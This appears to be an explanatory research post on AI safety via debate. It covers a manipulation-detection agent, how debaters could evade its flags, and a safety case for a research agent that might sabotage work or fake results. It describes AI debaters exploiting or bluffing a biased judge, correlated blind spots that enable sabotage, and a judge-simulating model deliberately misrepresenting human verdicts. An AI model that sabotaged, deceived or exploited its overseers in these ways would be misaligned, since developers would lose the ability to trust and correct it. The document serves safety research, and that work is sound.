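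Both the agent and the manipulative debater would learn from Psych-101, a collection of people's choices in psychology experiments. The tasks in these experiments, such as choosing between gambles, are very different from reading an argument. According to the proposal, nobody knows whether a model trained on these choices can recognise manipulation in a debate.

Better data would come from people judging matched arguments that use the same tactic to support a true claim and a false one, along with versions of both without the tactic. Their verdicts would show whether the tactic helps false claims more than true ones. Measuring that difference to within 3 percentage points would take about 17,000 independent verdicts per tactic, assuming verdicts split roughly evenly. At the detective-story study's rate of $4.50 per verdict, this would cost about $77,000.

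The agent's false alarms could hurt honest debaters. Suppose 50 of 1,000 claims are manipulative, and the agent catches 80% of them but also flags 10% of the rest. It would flag 40 manipulative claims and 95 legitimate ones. Hiding all 135 could remove evidence an honest debater needs. Warnings are safer, but they may not help much, because spotting the manipulated side didn't make people more accurate in the detective-story study.

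If the agent is fixed, the debaters could also learn to avoid its flags without becoming less manipulative. Developers could reduce the pressure to evade the agent by keeping its flags out of the rewards and using them only to choose debates for people to examine.

### What the debate safety case requires

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe for a particular use. Buhl and colleagues outline one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for example by faking results. The agent works in a data centre with no outside connection and sends back a research paper, after which the company resets the data centre. Debate training is supposed to keep the agent honest. Buhl and colleagues say current techniques can't yet support a strong safety case of this kind.

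Their case rests on four claims:

1. Training has taught the agent to play the debate game well.
2. An agent that plays the game well gives correct answers except in a small share of cases, ε.
3. Continued training during deployment keeps the error rate low.
4. The agent can't cause unacceptable harm with so few errors.

The second claim fails if the judge is biased, because an agent can play well by exploiting the judge. The first claim could still be true, but it would no longer be reassuring. Buhl and colleagues want an exploration guarantee, meaning evidence that the agent isn't avoiding strategies that would earn it more reward. Nobody yet knows how to provide one. But if the judge is biased, thorough exploration makes the agent more likely to find the bias.

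One suggested test is to keep the proposer fixed and train the critic further. If the proposer's reward doesn't fall much, the proposer probably wasn't holding back. But the reward would also fall if the critic learned to bluff the judge, so a large drop could reflect the judge's weakness rather than the proposer's behaviour.

The third claim depends on the same judge. Every few steps, debates about the agent's latest actions provide rewards for more training. That training corrects the agent when the judge is right but reinforces its mistakes otherwise.

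The fourth claim holds only if the error rate is low and harm requires many bad actions. Suppose sabotaging a project takes 10 bad actions out of 100, and 2% of actions are bad. If errors are independent, the chance of 10 or more bad actions in a project is about 1 in 29,000. If the judge has a blind spot that affects every action in 2% of projects, the average error rate is the same, but the chance of sabotage rises to 1 in 50. Resetting the data centre limits coordination between projects but doesn't make errors within a project independent.

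Buhl and colleagues expect human judges' random errors to average out during training, but systematic errors must stay below some limit. Because people can't judge every debate, a model would simulate their verdicts, and its systematic errors must also stay within a limit. That model might deliberately misrepresent human judgment to help the agent.

The authors suggest estimating human error by running trial debates on questions with known answers. On other questions, researchers could look for known biases but might miss others. The authors also don't know how low the error rate has to be. They suggest letting debaters block questions that people are likely to misjudge, which resembles Irving's rule for overwriting answers. They had prover-estimator debate in mind, but that protocol has no such feature. Guan and Hou also failed to train small models to play it.

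The case covers only questions about AI research and excludes value judgments, partly because human bias is expected to be weaker on research questions. Bowkis and colleagues are less optimistic about human judgment in AI safety research. Trial debates could help settle this disagreement, but only with trained debaters, because training changes which questions people have to judge.
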